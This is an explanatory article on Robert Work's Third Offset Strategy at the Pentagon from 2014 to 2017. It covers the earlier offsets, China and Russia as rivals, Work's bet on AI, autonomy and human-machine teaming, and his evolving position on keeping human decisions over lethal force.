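# Robert Work and the Third Offset Strategy: the Pentagon's bet on AI and autonomy, 2014–2017

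## What problem was Robert Work trying to solve?

Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 1 May 2014 to 14 July 2017, was the main author of the Third Offset Strategy (the Third Offset). It was an effort to regain the edge in conventional (non-nuclear) warfare that he believed the United States was losing to China and Russia. He expected that edge to come mainly from artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems. An offset strategy uses superior technology and new ways of fighting to counter a rival's military strength, rather than matching its numbers. Work believed the United States had pursued two such strategies during the Cold War and now needed a third. Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel made the effort official in November 2014, as part of the wider Defense Innovation Initiative.

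Work spent 27 years as a Marine Corps artillery officer and retired as a colonel in 2001. He then joined the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, where he wrote about how the armed forces could keep their technological advantage. He also learned there about a series of 1990s war games that pitted American forces against an opponent modelled on a rising China, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's history office. He became Under Secretary of the Navy in 2009 and head of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, in 2013. A year later he returned to the Pentagon as deputy secretary of defense, its second-ranking official. The deputy runs the department from day to day, and in *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset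 Strategy*, Work compared the secretary to a company's chief executive and the deputy to its chief operating officer.

### The two earlier offsets

The first offset dates from the 1950s, when the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its key allies in Western Europe. Gentile and colleagues recount that President Dwight Eisenhower thought matching those numbers would cripple the American economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons instead, including small ones for use on the battlefield. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, a December 2015 speech at CNAS, Work (2015) recalled the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon the size of a football that the Army meant to give to battalion commanders. Once the Soviet Union had a nuclear arsenal to match, any use of a battlefield nuclear weapon would have risked a general nuclear war,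 and American leaders no longer found their own deterrent credible.

Soviet planners had also worked out how to attack under a nuclear threat. They would send wave after wave of troops at a single point in NATO's line, accept the loss of the first waves, and push armoured groups so deep into NATO's rear that the alliance would not dare to use nuclear weapons there. In 1973 the Pentagon began a study of how to respond. One option was to make nuclear weapons more usable, but the department's leaders preferred conventional guided munitions. These were bombs, missiles and shells that would steer themselves to a target and almost never miss.

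Guided missiles are of little use against tanks that nobody has found. *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game*, a 2019 CNAS paper by Work and his former Pentagon aide Greg Grant, describes how a project named Assault Breaker linked sensors to weapons. An airborne radar looked for vehicles far behind the front, a ground station turned the radar data into targets and passed them on, and missiles and bombs released guided anti-tank submunitions. This was an early battle network, the linked sensors, command posts, weapons and supply systems that a force uses to find and strike targets. (Work dated the demonstration to 1977 in his speech, but the 2019 paper's fuller chronology says that William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, ordered the project in 1978 and the parts came together in 1982.) According to Work and Grant, the Soviet General Staff concluded that such a network could achieve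 effects comparable to those of tactical nuclear weapons.

Nobody in Eisenhower's Pentagon spoke of a "first offset". Work got the label from Paul Kaminski, an assistant to Perry in the 1970s who had played a leading part in developing stealth aircraft. In a talk that appeared on YouTube in January 2014, Kaminski described an "offset strategy" that the United States had used twice. Work watched the video and then spoke with Kaminski, and he told Gentile and colleagues that it gave him the narrative "hook" for his own ideas. He also liked the parallel between 2014, when the armed forces were coming out of Iraq and Afghanistan, and the 1970s, when they had just come out of Vietnam and found that they had missed a generation of modernisation.

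Gentile and colleagues question how much this history proves, because the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, never invaded Western Europe, and so neither offset ever faced the attack it was meant to stop. Nobody knows whether American technology would have let NATO repel a Soviet offensive. Supporters of the second offset usually point to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition beat the world's fourth-largest army within six weeks. But Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union, and according to Work and Grant's paper for CNAS, guided munitions made up only 8 percent of the conventional weapons that American forces used.

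But Work's claim was about deterrence, and for that the Soviet reaction is better evidence than a desert war. If Soviet generals believed that their plan of attack would fail, the new weapons had achieved much of their purpose, although this doesn't show whether Moscow would have attacked without them. The first offset is a weaker precedent. Work told the CNAS audience that it had worked, but when taking questions he recalled that the Army spent 1956 to 1961 trying to reorganise its divisions for a nuclear battlefield and gave up because the technology was beyond it. Some of his colleagues did not much mind whether the story was accurate. Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former senior intelligence official, told the RAND historians that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped Work to inspire people.

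### Parity in guided munitions

Work had set out the military problem before he took office. In January 2014, he and Shawn Brimley, director of studies at CNAS, called on the United States to prepare for wars in which uncrewed and autonomous systems would play a central part (Work and Brimley 2014). The title of their report, *20YY*, stands for an unspecified year, to avoid arguments about the date. Much of the report, however, deals with guided munitions and what happens when everyone has them.

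Most unguided weapons miss, and they miss by more as the range grows. In the Second World War, American bombers could expect only half the bombs in a salvo to fall within 3,300 feet of the aim point. An army with such weapons has to mass guns, aircraft and troops to be sure of hitting anything. A guided weapon is as accurate at its longest range as at its shortest, so the attacker needs only enough shots to overwhelm the defences around the target, and a small, scattered force can beat a large one. Work and Brimley saw the United States as the first country to exploit this on a large scale. Guided weapons made up less than 10 percent of the munitions it used in the 1991 Gulf War and nearly 65 percent in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

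This holds only while the other side lacks the same weapons. Once both sides can fire dense, accurate salvos, the American habit of gathering ships, aircraft and supplies at a few large bases near the fighting becomes a weakness. Defence is also expensive. Work and Brimley assumed that a defender would fire two interceptors, at $10 million to $15 million each, to be sure of stopping one ballistic missile. They judged that spending $20 million to $30 million on each incoming missile was a losing proposition in a long exchange.

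By December 2015 Work was saying this moment had nearly come. He described the years since 1989 as an unparalleled period when the United States was the only great power, and he dated its end to China's land reclamation in the South China Sea from December 2013 and Russia's annexation of Crimea in March 2014. The American lead had shrunk partly because China and Russia were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions, and the technology was spreading to Iran and to armed groups such as Hezbollah. It had also shrunk because fourteen years of war in the Middle East had absorbed the Pentagon's attention, and its weapons programmes had been slow to adapt. Work did not think anyone should be surprised, because Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's long-serving head of net assessment, had predicted such parity in 1993.

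It is harder to say how close China and Russia had come to military parity with the United States. Gentile and colleagues treat their gains as a perception among American defence planners and explicitly do not address whether intelligence assessments agreed. Work spoke of "rough" parity, and he worried less about how many missiles an opponent had than about what it could do with them in a particular place.

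The Pentagon worried about anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of long-range missiles, air defences and similar weapons to keep an enemy out of a region or stop it operating there. American strategy assumes that the United States can send overwhelming force across an ocean. Work divided the threat to that assumption into three problems. American forces would first have to break into a region against an opponent whose long-range missile strikes matched their own in density, accuracy and range. Once inside, they would have to fight an enemy with equally advanced conventional weapons. They would also have to do both under intense cyber and electronic attack.

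For the first problem, Work pointed to the missiles that Russia was then firing into Syria from ships, submarines and bombers, and to the large exercises of China's missile force. For the other two, he looked to eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian commanders had told the Americans that Russian artillery struck their units within minutes of the units switching on a radio. Small drones helped the Russian side find targets. Russian jamming of satellite navigation brought down Ukrainian drones, and jamming of the fuses in artillery shells turned the shells into duds. Work concluded that automated battle networks had made war faster. This conclusion begins to lead towards AI, because a headquarters that takes an hour to decide cannot keep up with artillery that can strike within minutes of a radio signal.

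The war in Ukraine provided strong evidence about jamming and the speed of artillery, but little about crossing the Pacific. Work's staff had also studied the kind of fighting seen in Ukraine the least. When Brimley asked him that day how infantry would cross the last hundred yards against guided weapons, Work admitted that the Pentagon had studied this less than how to break into a region.

Work's aim was deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would fail. This required better technology, new units and doctrines to use it, and public demonstrations, so that an opponent would expect to lose even after a successful opening move. Work liked that a force built for this purpose is also the one best placed to win if deterrence fails. He stressed that he was not preparing the country for war. *Great-Power Competition Aims for Deterrence, Not War*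 (Pellerin, 2016) reports him making that case at a Washington forum the following March.

Guided munitions make denial difficult, however, because they favour whoever shoots first. The war games of the 1990s had suggested this, and Work continued to believe it. In an October 2018 interview, published in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* as *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), he said that an early advantage compounds, that incentives to strike first are therefore very high, and that American forces would probably have to absorb the first strike in a war with China. An attacker who believes this may think a surprise salvo would decide the war, and deterrence by denial has to remove that belief. Work's solution was a force that could survive the first strike and immediately counterattack. Much of the Third Offset depends on whether such a force is possible.

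### China as the lasting competitor

Work thought China, a rising power, probably embodied "a more enduring strategic challenge" than Russia, which he called a resurgent great power with very challenging long-term prospects. The economic comparison in his 2019 paper with Grant explains why. At its height, the Soviet economy was about 40 percent of the size of the American one. China's had reached roughly 63 percent by 2017, and by purchasing power it had already overtaken the United States in 2014. China could therefore afford to keep up with a third offset, although the Soviet Union had been unable to afford to keep up with the second.

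This was awkward for a deputy secretary to say. According to Gentile and colleagues, Work was among those who complained that President Barack Obama's White House, hoping for better relations with Beijing, rejected any wording that cast China as a possible adversary until the end. The intelligence agencies had not reached agreement either. They could see that China's capabilities were growing but could not tell how China intended to use them.

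Work got around the difficulty by planning against capabilities rather than intentions. He borrowed the political scientist John Mearsheimer's definition of a great power as a state that could put up a serious conventional fight against the strongest power and has nuclear forces able to survive a first strike. By that test, Work said, China and Russia were great powers already or well on their way. In June 2015 he told a conference on Chinese air and space power that he hoped for a constructive relationship but that the Pentagon could not overlook its competitive side, according to the South China Morning Post's *China challenging US military superiority in air, space, says senior Pentagon official*. After leaving office, he stressed in the *China's Competitive Strategy* interview that American strategy documents, by then including the 2018 National Defense Strategy, called China a competitor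 or rival, not an enemy.

Work and Grant later argued, in a paper for CNAS, that China had been running its own offset strategy since the 1990s. Their account starts with the Gulf War, which showed Chinese leaders what guided munitions could do. In 1996 the United States answered Chinese missile tests near Taiwan by sending two carrier groups, which China could not even track. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing did not believe Washington's claim that it was a mistake. Chinese defence spending rose by at least 620 percent in real terms between 1996 and 2015, or about 11 percent a year. Work and Grant divide the strategy into three phases. China would compete first from inferiority, then from rough parity, when it might deter American intervention near its coast, and finally from superiority, when it could push American forces out to the more distant island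 chains of the Pacific. The means included industrial espionage, attacks on the opponent's battle network, long-range missiles for striking first, secret weapons held back until war, and leadership in AI.

Work and Grant infer a single plan from China's spending and missiles, but they acknowledge that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way. Their account also allows a milder reading of the earlier phases. Missiles that keep American carriers away from Taiwan could serve Beijing whether it wants to seize the island or only to avoid another humiliation like that of 1996. A planner who looks only at capabilities cannot tell which aim Beijing has, but can tell what American ships would face in either case, which is what Work needed to know.

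### Why Work expected no lasting lead

Work warned in 2015 that the third offset would not give the United States a decades-long advantage like the one it had gained from the second. In the 1970s the Pentagon had bet on advanced information technology because it knew that the Soviet Union could not follow. But advances in AI and autonomy came from commercial firms, so they would be "available to everybody". The other technologies that Work and Brimley had listed in *20YY* (advanced computing, miniature electronics and small, powerful batteries) also came from markets that the Pentagon did not control. At least 75 countries were already investing in uncrewed systems.

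Matt Turpin, who advised two vice chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave Gentile and colleagues the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear. He said the United States had blocked its export to the Soviet Union in the 1980s because Soviet engineers might have learned something from its electronics. By the mid-2010s, such a ban would have been pointless because Chinese firms supplied the components.

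Work thought the 1920s and 1930s offered a better comparison. Radios, aircraft and motor vehicles were then available to every army, and Germany gained its advantage by combining them into a new way of fighting. He expected the same of AI. Whoever first built the technology into units and tactics would take the lead, others would copy it, and the leader would have to move ahead again. He told his audience that he did not mind fast followers so long as the United States was a "fast leader". He would not promise that the quality of American troops would be an enduring advantage, though he thought it a marked one at the start. He was not wholly consistent, because near the end of the same speech he asked for Congress's help so that the country could "maintain a lasting advantage". The two statements are compatible only if the lasting advantage is a series of short leads, each of which has to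 be won separately.

Within three years, Work thought his warning was coming true. China had a national plan to catch up with the United States in AI by 2020. In the *China's Competitive Strategy* interview of October 2018, he said it had already done so, with broad parity in computer vision, machine learning and natural language processing. China gained technology by stealing data as well as through open markets. Work cited a study by Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's former acquisition chief, of how long each country takes to produce a new fighter aircraft. The two countries spent about the same time on development and production engineering, but stolen data let China spend much less time on research and prototypes.

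Parity was Work's own estimate, and in the same interview he gave a reason to distrust all such estimates. During the Cold War, analysts could count an opponent's forces from satellite images. AI is hidden inside weapons and command systems, so he expected its full capabilities to stay unknown until someone used them in a conflict. He advised assuming that one is losing the race. This secrecy is also a problem for deterrence by denial, because an advantage the other side cannot see will not discourage it from attacking.

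## How were AI and autonomy supposed to restore the advantage?

Work wanted American battle networks to act faster than Chinese and Russian ones, and he expected AI and autonomy to make that possible. He took much of this from the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense. In November 2014 the Pentagon's acquisition chief asked the board what was preventing wider military use of autonomy. According to the transcript in the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work told a forum in California a year later that every board member had said they believed AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point, though they couldn't prove it.

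In the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the board's co-chairs concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value, though they called the change "difficult to quantify." They used the term autonomous for a system that chooses among courses of action to reach a goal, within limits somebody has set, unlike an automated system, which follows fixed rules.

Most of the board's evidence came from business. Payment card companies were checking more than 1,200 transactions a second and detecting fraud within 10 milliseconds. Amazon had bought a maker of warehouse robots. The Pentagon owned many uncrewed vehicles, but people still steered the vast majority by remote control. These examples showed that the technology was improving quickly and that the armed forces were behind, but not that the technology would win battles. The board also did not look in any depth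 at how autonomous systems might fail catastrophically, as the Federation of American Scientists noted in *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"*.

Three Pentagon reviews also gave Work reason for confidence, because they covered different future periods and still agreed with one another 70 to 75 percent of the time. Their agreement is weaker evidence than a test, since the reviewers worked for the same department and watched the same trends. Work seems to have known this. In his December 2015 speech, he called the plan a hypothesis and said the next budget would pay for war games, experiments and demonstrations to check it.

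In a talk a year later, recorded in Brookings' *Investing in the Future of U.S. Defense During a Time of Transition* (2016), Work explained where the machines would be used. His model of a battle network was Britain's air defence in the Second World War. Radar and spotters with binoculars reported to underground command centres, the centres directed fighters and anti-aircraft guns, and a maintenance system kept everything running. AI could speed up all four parts. Work later added, in *An extract from the chapter AI, Autonomy, and the Third Offset Strategy*, that nobody expected the machines to be free of error. If they decided faster than people and no worse, American forces could keep up a pace that an opponent could not match. This standard is harder for the whole network to meet than for any single machine, because a fast sensor gains little if its report then waits an hour for a decision.

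### The five technology areas

Work put learning machines first, meaning systems that improve from data. He was thinking mainly of deep learning, which finds patterns by passing data through many layers of simple calculations. One use was to warn of covert aggression, such as that of the "little green men", the Russian soldiers without insignia who appeared in Crimea in 2014. AI specialists had assured him that spotting such an operation early was "nothing more than a big data analytics problem". Another use was electronic warfare. When an American jamming aircraft met an unfamiliar radar signal, the crew used to fly home and give the problem to engineers, who might have an answer some time later. Two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aimed to let a machine work out the answer during the same flight.

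The jamming example is more convincing because an aircraft meets many signals on a mission and can often observe how a radar reacts, which gives the machine data to learn from. Covert invasions are rare, and whoever plans the next one will try not to repeat the last. Work had made much the same objection to fully automated systems at the California forum, saying that their algorithms rely on old data while a thinking adversary keeps changing its strategy. He also told the Brookings audience that an intruder could "dicker with" a learning machine to make it learn the wrong things, and that he had asked the Defense Science Board for a second study on countering AI.

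Human-machine collaboration, the next area, means machines helping people to make better and faster decisions. Work's favourite example was the F-35 fighter, whose computers combine data from sensors around the aircraft and display the result inside the pilot's helmet. Work saw the F-35 as a flying computer whose pilot would understand the fight sooner than the opponent did, so he thought critics who complained that it could not out-turn the much older F-16 were judging it by the wrong standard. He believed the helmet could reduce friction, the confusion and delay that slow every operation, but would never remove chance.

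Assisted human operations meant using equipment to help a person do a physical or routine job. Work compared it to the warning that sounds when a car drifts out of its lane. He expected infantry to carry wearable electronics with "combat apps" and displays in front of their eyes, and perhaps to wear exoskeletons. DARPA was also trying to automate enough of a cockpit to reduce the crew. Work distinguished this from "enhanced" operations, such as genetically modifying soldiers to go 48 hours without sleep. He said that America's adversaries were pursuing enhancement and that it frightened him, but in neither talk did he give evidence that they were pursuing it.

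In human-machine combat teaming, people and uncrewed systems carry out an operation together. The Army was already pairing Apache helicopters with Gray Eagle drones, and the Navy was pairing P-8 patrol aircraft with Triton drones. A single drone often needed several operators, but Work hoped one mission commander could direct a whole swarm. He also described large uncrewed submarines that would release smaller ones, which would release even smaller ones and form a network.

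Putting a swarm under one commander reduces the need for operators only if the commander can keep up. Tom Greco, an Army intelligence chief quoted in Breaking Defense's *Centaur Army*, asked how an Apache pilot was supposed to manage numerous autonomous systems while flying the helicopter. Paul Kaminski, from whom Work had taken the word "offset", suggested something like a set of six knobs, each giving four uncrewed wingmen a standard task. This would reduce the pilot's workload by leaving more decisions to the uncrewed aircraft, though how much Work would let them decide when the task was to fire is a separate question.

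The last area was network-enabled semi-autonomous weapons, which share data with other parts of the force but engage only targets, or kinds of target, that an operator has selected. They had to keep working under cyber and electronic attack. In the Cold War the Pentagon had paid to shield its major systems against the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, and Work thought cyber protection should become just as routine. The department was modifying the Small Diameter Bomb, a guided bomb, to find its target without GPS. Most American equipment dated from before these threats, and in December 2016 Work said he would fix it before building a larger force.

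### Seven missiles

In a December 2015 speech, Work gave an example of how the parts would work together. In it, American forces fire seven missiles at a group of enemy warships. One flies high and observes the ships' defences. It detects something not in its library of known defences and reports it over the network. A learning machine analyses the report and recommends a response. The mission commander approves an adjustment, new instructions go into the software of the next seven missiles, and the second salvo does better than the first.

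The missile first has to survive long enough to observe the defence, but flying high makes it easier to see and shoot down. It must also recognise that what it has detected is new. The Defense Science Board called this skill anomaly recognition. It expected the skill in the near term, along with the ability to generate options and to learn by watching, but did not list it among the capabilities available in 2015.

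The report then has to get through enemy jamming. The learning machine must draw a sound conclusion from very little data, perhaps a single observation, which the enemy may have staged to mislead it. The commander has to understand the recommendation well enough to reject a bad one before the next salvo. Finally, the new software has to reach the missiles intact and work without the months of testing that a weapon normally gets. If each of these five steps (observing, reporting, learning, approving and updating) had an independent 90 percent chance of success, the whole chain would succeed about 59 percent of the time.

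Most of these failures would do limited harm. If the report never arrives, the commander fires the second salvo unchanged and loses little except time. A false lesson is worse, because it could make seven missiles fail in the same way. An intruder in the network is worse still, because an attacker would want to control a channel that can rewrite a missile's software during a battle.

Work acknowledged "a lot of skepticism" within the Pentagon that anyone could perfect and protect such a network. He replied that good design from the start and defences that learn made it possible, and that it was in any case a requirement, though needing the network did not make it feasible. Brent Sadler (2016), a Navy captain who supported the strategy, warned in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy* that attackers could get in through the communications people use to control machines.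 He expected this danger, and the need for speed, to push the armed forces towards more autonomy and less communication.

That remedy would change Work's example, because a missile that communicates less gives the commander less to approve. His own later chapter describes something closer to this. Weapons pass information about enemy defences to the salvo behind them, which "could then modify their attack plans", and the sentence doesn't mention a commander. Work still described the systems as human-supervised, but he also expected them to perform better than older networks when communications failed, which is when a supervisor can do the least.

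### The chess analogy

Work used chess to argue for keeping people in the network. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. In 2005 a "freestyle" tournament allowed people and computers to enter in any combination, and two amateurs with three ordinary computers won the $20,000 prize against grandmasters and powerful machines. Chess players call such a partnership a centaur, after the mythical half-human, half-horse. Work thought the 2005 result mattered more than Deep Blue's win. In his version of the partnership, the person would supply strategy and the computer tactics.

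Kasparov drew a slightly different lesson. In an essay for The New York Review of Books, quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he credited the amateurs' skill in "coaching" their computers. Weak players had beaten stronger ones by using a better process. This lesson fits Work's broader case rather well, because it makes training and organisation more important than having the best machine.

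Centaurs took first place throughout a series of eight such tournaments between 2005 and 2008, even though chess programs were already stronger than any person, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024). But engines kept improving, and the effect on centaurs is clearest in correspondence chess, where players may use any engine and think about a move for days. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, the world correspondence champion, describes how he could still surprise opponents in 2017 with moves that engines at first misjudged. Once engines based on neural networks arrived, he writes, strong tournaments began to end without a single win.

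Edwards won his title with two wins and 14 draws. One win followed an opponent's clerical error, and the other came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found one ordinary decisive result in the remaining 120 games of the final. The draws show that human skill added to a top engine now almost never decides a game between well-equipped opponents. They don't prove that the human contributes nothing, since two perfect players would probably draw as well.

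Shoresh and Loewenstein tested the partnership more directly by simulating it. They paired Maia, a program that imitates good amateur players, with Leela, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" program picked between them. Each team played 1,000 games against a third engine, with one point for a win and half for a draw. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia averaged 0.40 points alone and Leela 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the pair averaged 0.48 to 0.50. A manager trained only to recognise which partner did better in which positions reached 0.54. An "oracle", which could simulate both partners and the opponent, reached 0.80.

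The researchers then paired Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. At the smallest mismatch, the managers still did better than Leela alone, but at larger ones they did not. The oracle continued to make considerable gains, mostly by following the weaker player on a few important moves. So the imitation human could help, but no realistic manager could identify when to use its moves. Real centaurs can discuss a position and look things up, which Maia and Leela could not.

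How damaging this is for Work depends on what the human has to achieve. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) distinguish augmentation from synergy. Augmentation is the team's score minus the person's score alone, while synergy is the team's score minus that of whichever partner does better alone. If a person scores 50, a machine 80 and the two together 70, augmentation is 20 and synergy is minus 10. They cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone that found augmentation but no synergy on average across many experiments.

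The F-35 needs only augmentation. Nobody was proposing to fly it without a pilot, so a helmet that makes the pilot better is worth having. When an opponent has handed the whole job to a machine, Work's argument needs synergy, meaning that a person and machine together must outperform the machine alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi argue that once a machine is far better at a particular decision, a person has many more chances to spoil its choice than to improve it. They think people can still add value by setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions. War also has more exceptions than chess, where the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board. That supports using Work's centaur to plan a campaign, but much less to intercept a missile, where he agreed there was no time for a person to help.

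### Would authoritarian states automate fully?

Work believed that the United States would face opponents who had made exactly that choice. His argument ran roughly as follows:

1. Authoritarian governments do not trust their people and regard them as the weak link in the military machine.
2. They will therefore prefer fully automated systems.
3. Americans grow up with the same technology but in a democracy, and their commanders trust them to improvise.
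4. People who improvise with the help of machines will beat machines that work alone.

The United States would therefore start with an advantage that is harder to copy than software. Work supported the second premise with the example of the Soviet Union, which had planned a completely automatic version of the battle network. American forces had instead connected people through chat rooms, so a pilot returning from a mission could tell the next pilot what had failed. Work also quoted General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, as saying that "a fully roboticized unit" might soon exist and carry out military operations on its own. Work called the remark recent, but Sadler traces it to a February 2013 article.

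Gerasimov was predicting what technology would allow, and the quotation does not mention distrust of Russian soldiers. The Soviet case is better evidence, but it is one case. States also have other reasons to automate, some of which apply to the United States. In his later chapter, Work expected American forces to rely more and more on uncrewed systems, partly because an active-duty service member cost well over $100,000 a year. The fourth premise repeats the chess analogy, which is weakest for the tasks machines do best. An authoritarian state that automated only those tasks would give up very little.

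If rivals did not automate, Work argued, they would have to give junior soldiers more initiative to compete, which would make their armed forces more meritocratic and, he hoped, more democratic. At the California forum he called this an enduring advantage and said it would make war less likely. The argument favours America whether or not rivals automate, so it is hard to say what would prove it wrong. A rival with the same machines and more independent officers would also be more dangerous for some time before it became friendlier, if it ever did.

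He was less sure a month later, when a journalist asked whether the United States had anything that China and Russia could not duplicate. He praised the inventiveness of American troops with a story about submarine crews who, bored on a 90-day patrol, built a device that measured the electrical resistance of sweets to find the ones with peanut butter inside. But he would not promise that this edge would last. If rivals learned to let their junior leaders experiment and fail better than the Americans did, he said, "that's going to be a problem". Paul Scharre, who had worked with him at CNAS, told Breaking Defense that if people were the main American advantage, institutions were the main disadvantage, because a slow bureaucracy turned good ideas into "bloated Death Stars".

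### The charge of putting technology first

After the December speech, Shawn Brimley, Work's co-author on *20YY*, told him that some critics thought enthusiasts for new technology misunderstood the human nature of war and neglected readiness, personnel and the placing of forces around the world. This frustrated Work. He said he needed no convincing that war was a human endeavour. The whole purpose of the third offset, he said, was to make people more effective in combat, which was why the word "human" was in the names of the technologies. He added that no one could separate technology from the units that used it, and returned to the example of Germany between the wars, whose new way of fighting also required officers trained to act on their own judgement.

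Adam Elkus, a doctoral student in computational social science, had already explained in War on the Rocks' *Man, the Machine, and War* why good intentions might not be enough. Engineers have long known an "irony of automation", in which replacing people to make work easier creates new problems for those who remain. Elkus wrote that American strategists had considered the centaur in some form since the First World War, and he quoted the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 proposed that people set the goals while computers did the routine work. He did not object to the idea, but he worried that the human half would be neglected. Soldiers' practices and doctrine would have to be put into a form that a machine could process, and each partner would have to learn how the other worked.

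*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a more recent critique in the Texas National Security Review, goes further and disputes the belief that more machines and fewer people will bring favourable outcomes in war. It argues that when a war is existential and the two sides are technologically equal, each escalates in response to the other until only large numbers of people can decide the outcome. Work expected the two sides to have nearly equal technology, so the argument applies directly to the war he was trying to deter. His reply to Brimley doesn't answer it, because making each soldier more effective doesn't help a country that runs out of soldiers.

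All five of Work's areas are technologies, and none is a new kind of unit or a new way to fight a campaign, though he has a good defence against the simpler charge that he cared only about gadgets. The second offset had AirLand Battle, a doctrine for how the Army and Air Force would strike Soviet forces far behind the front. Work told the California audience that a third offset would begin when the Army started to think about what AirLand Battle should look like in an age of electronic and cyber warfare. He called the current stage "a period of experimentation".

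## Would Work let a machine decide to kill?

As deputy secretary, Work said he would not let a machine decide to kill, except in defence against attacks too fast for people to handle. In 2017 he insisted that a person choose the target. In 2021, after leaving office, he still required a human decision, but it could be just the decision to start the attack, and he defended weapons that then find and choose their own targets.

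### The rule and its exception

Work said in his December 2015 speech at CNAS that "humans should be the only ones to decide when to use lethal force". He made an exception for attacks that come at machine speed, against which he wanted a machine that could protect American forces. One example was Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets but holds fire when it calculates that a rocket will only hit dirt. The other was cyber defence, where a person cannot respond quickly enough to a determined intruder, so a learning machine has to respond instead.

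Neither example is much of a test. Iron Dome's targets have nobody on board, and the decision Work credited to the machine was a decision not to shoot. Cyber defence need not injure anyone. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air defence systems are harder cases. Both date from the 1980s and have automatic modes for raids that would overwhelm their operators, as Work later recounted in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Those raids may include crewed aircraft, so a system in automatic mode may kill people.

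Work came closer to addressing this problem in Brussels in April 2016, when he imagined 60 missiles arriving at once. He said no person could sort them all out, so "the human will make the decision, but the machine protects", doing exactly what it was programmed to do. This makes sense only if the human decision comes before the attack, when somebody switches the system on and sets its limits. Work ruled out a weapon that chooses which person to shoot from a group on a battlefield.

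Work was less careful with his terms than with his rule. In the December speech, he listed "semi-autonomous weapons" as the last of his five technology areas, but a few minutes later he called it "autonomous weapons". At the California forum a month earlier, he had used only "autonomous weapons", according to the Department of Defense transcript. Under the Pentagon's definitions, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, whereas an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further operator action. Work was probably using shorthand, because the weapons he described, such as missiles fired at a known group of warships, fit the narrower term.

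### Stricter than the Pentagon's own policy

The distinction comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The department issued it in November 2012, after weapon designers asked how much autonomy was allowed. The directive requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets up a process for senior officials to approve or reject new uses of autonomy, and does not ban autonomous weapons.

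The directive also does not require a person to approve each engagement. Specialists say a human is "in the loop" when the weapon waits for a person before it continues, and "on the loop" when the weapon acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Work noted in 2021 that the directive requires neither, though some readers think it requires one or the other.

In Work's reading, even a semi-autonomous weapon could select individual targets. The CBU-105, which American forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, flies to a group of vehicles and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle. Work classed the weapon as semi-autonomous because an operator chooses the group, although no person chooses which vehicle each skeet will hit. He acknowledged that some people read the directive differently.

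Work promised more than this in his speeches. In Brussels he said that humans would always make decisions on lethal force, "period. End of story". That October he told The New York Times that "there will always be a man in the loop" for life-and-death decisions, in an interview excerpted in Robohub's *The Pentagon's 'Terminator Conundrum'* (2016). In May 2017 he told an AI conference that the Pentagon would not design weapons "that decide what target to hit", according to Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* (2017). His example was a missile launched with a list of five targets in order of priority. If it could not find the fifth, it would have to dive into the ocean or destroy itself rather than attack something else.

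That missile is semi-autonomous. The directive would have let senior officials approve a missile that searched for a sixth target, but Work said the Pentagon would not build one. Taken literally, requiring a man in the loop would rule out even the CBU-105. He probably meant that a person would choose the targets and order the attack, not supervise every step.

### An adversary that delegates more

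A rule that slows American weapons could put the United States at a disadvantage against an opponent without one, and Work already expected authoritarian rivals to automate more than the United States. The columnist David Ignatius interviewed him at a Washington Post forum on 30 March 2016. Work told him that the Pentagon would not "delegate lethal authority" to machines, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*. The only exceptions he made were for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare. Pellerin, who covered the event for the Pentagon's news service, quotes him in nearly the same words.

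But Work also said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would have to decide how best to compete. The news agency AFP, in *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016), took this as a hint that the policy could change. That reading goes slightly beyond what he said, because the United States could also compete by jamming the rival's machines or protecting its own forces better. Still, he did not promise to keep the rule whatever the rival did, and he said the Pentagon had not "fully figured out" the issue.

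Five months later Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, was much blunter. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports him describing an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret and aimed, then waited for a person to pull the trigger. Kendall said it would take "nothing" to automate the last step, and that others would do it. Software spreads easily, so he expected rivals to have comparable autonomy and to use it more ruthlessly. He thought Work might be right that people with machines make better decisions than machines alone, but did not know how long that would stay true.

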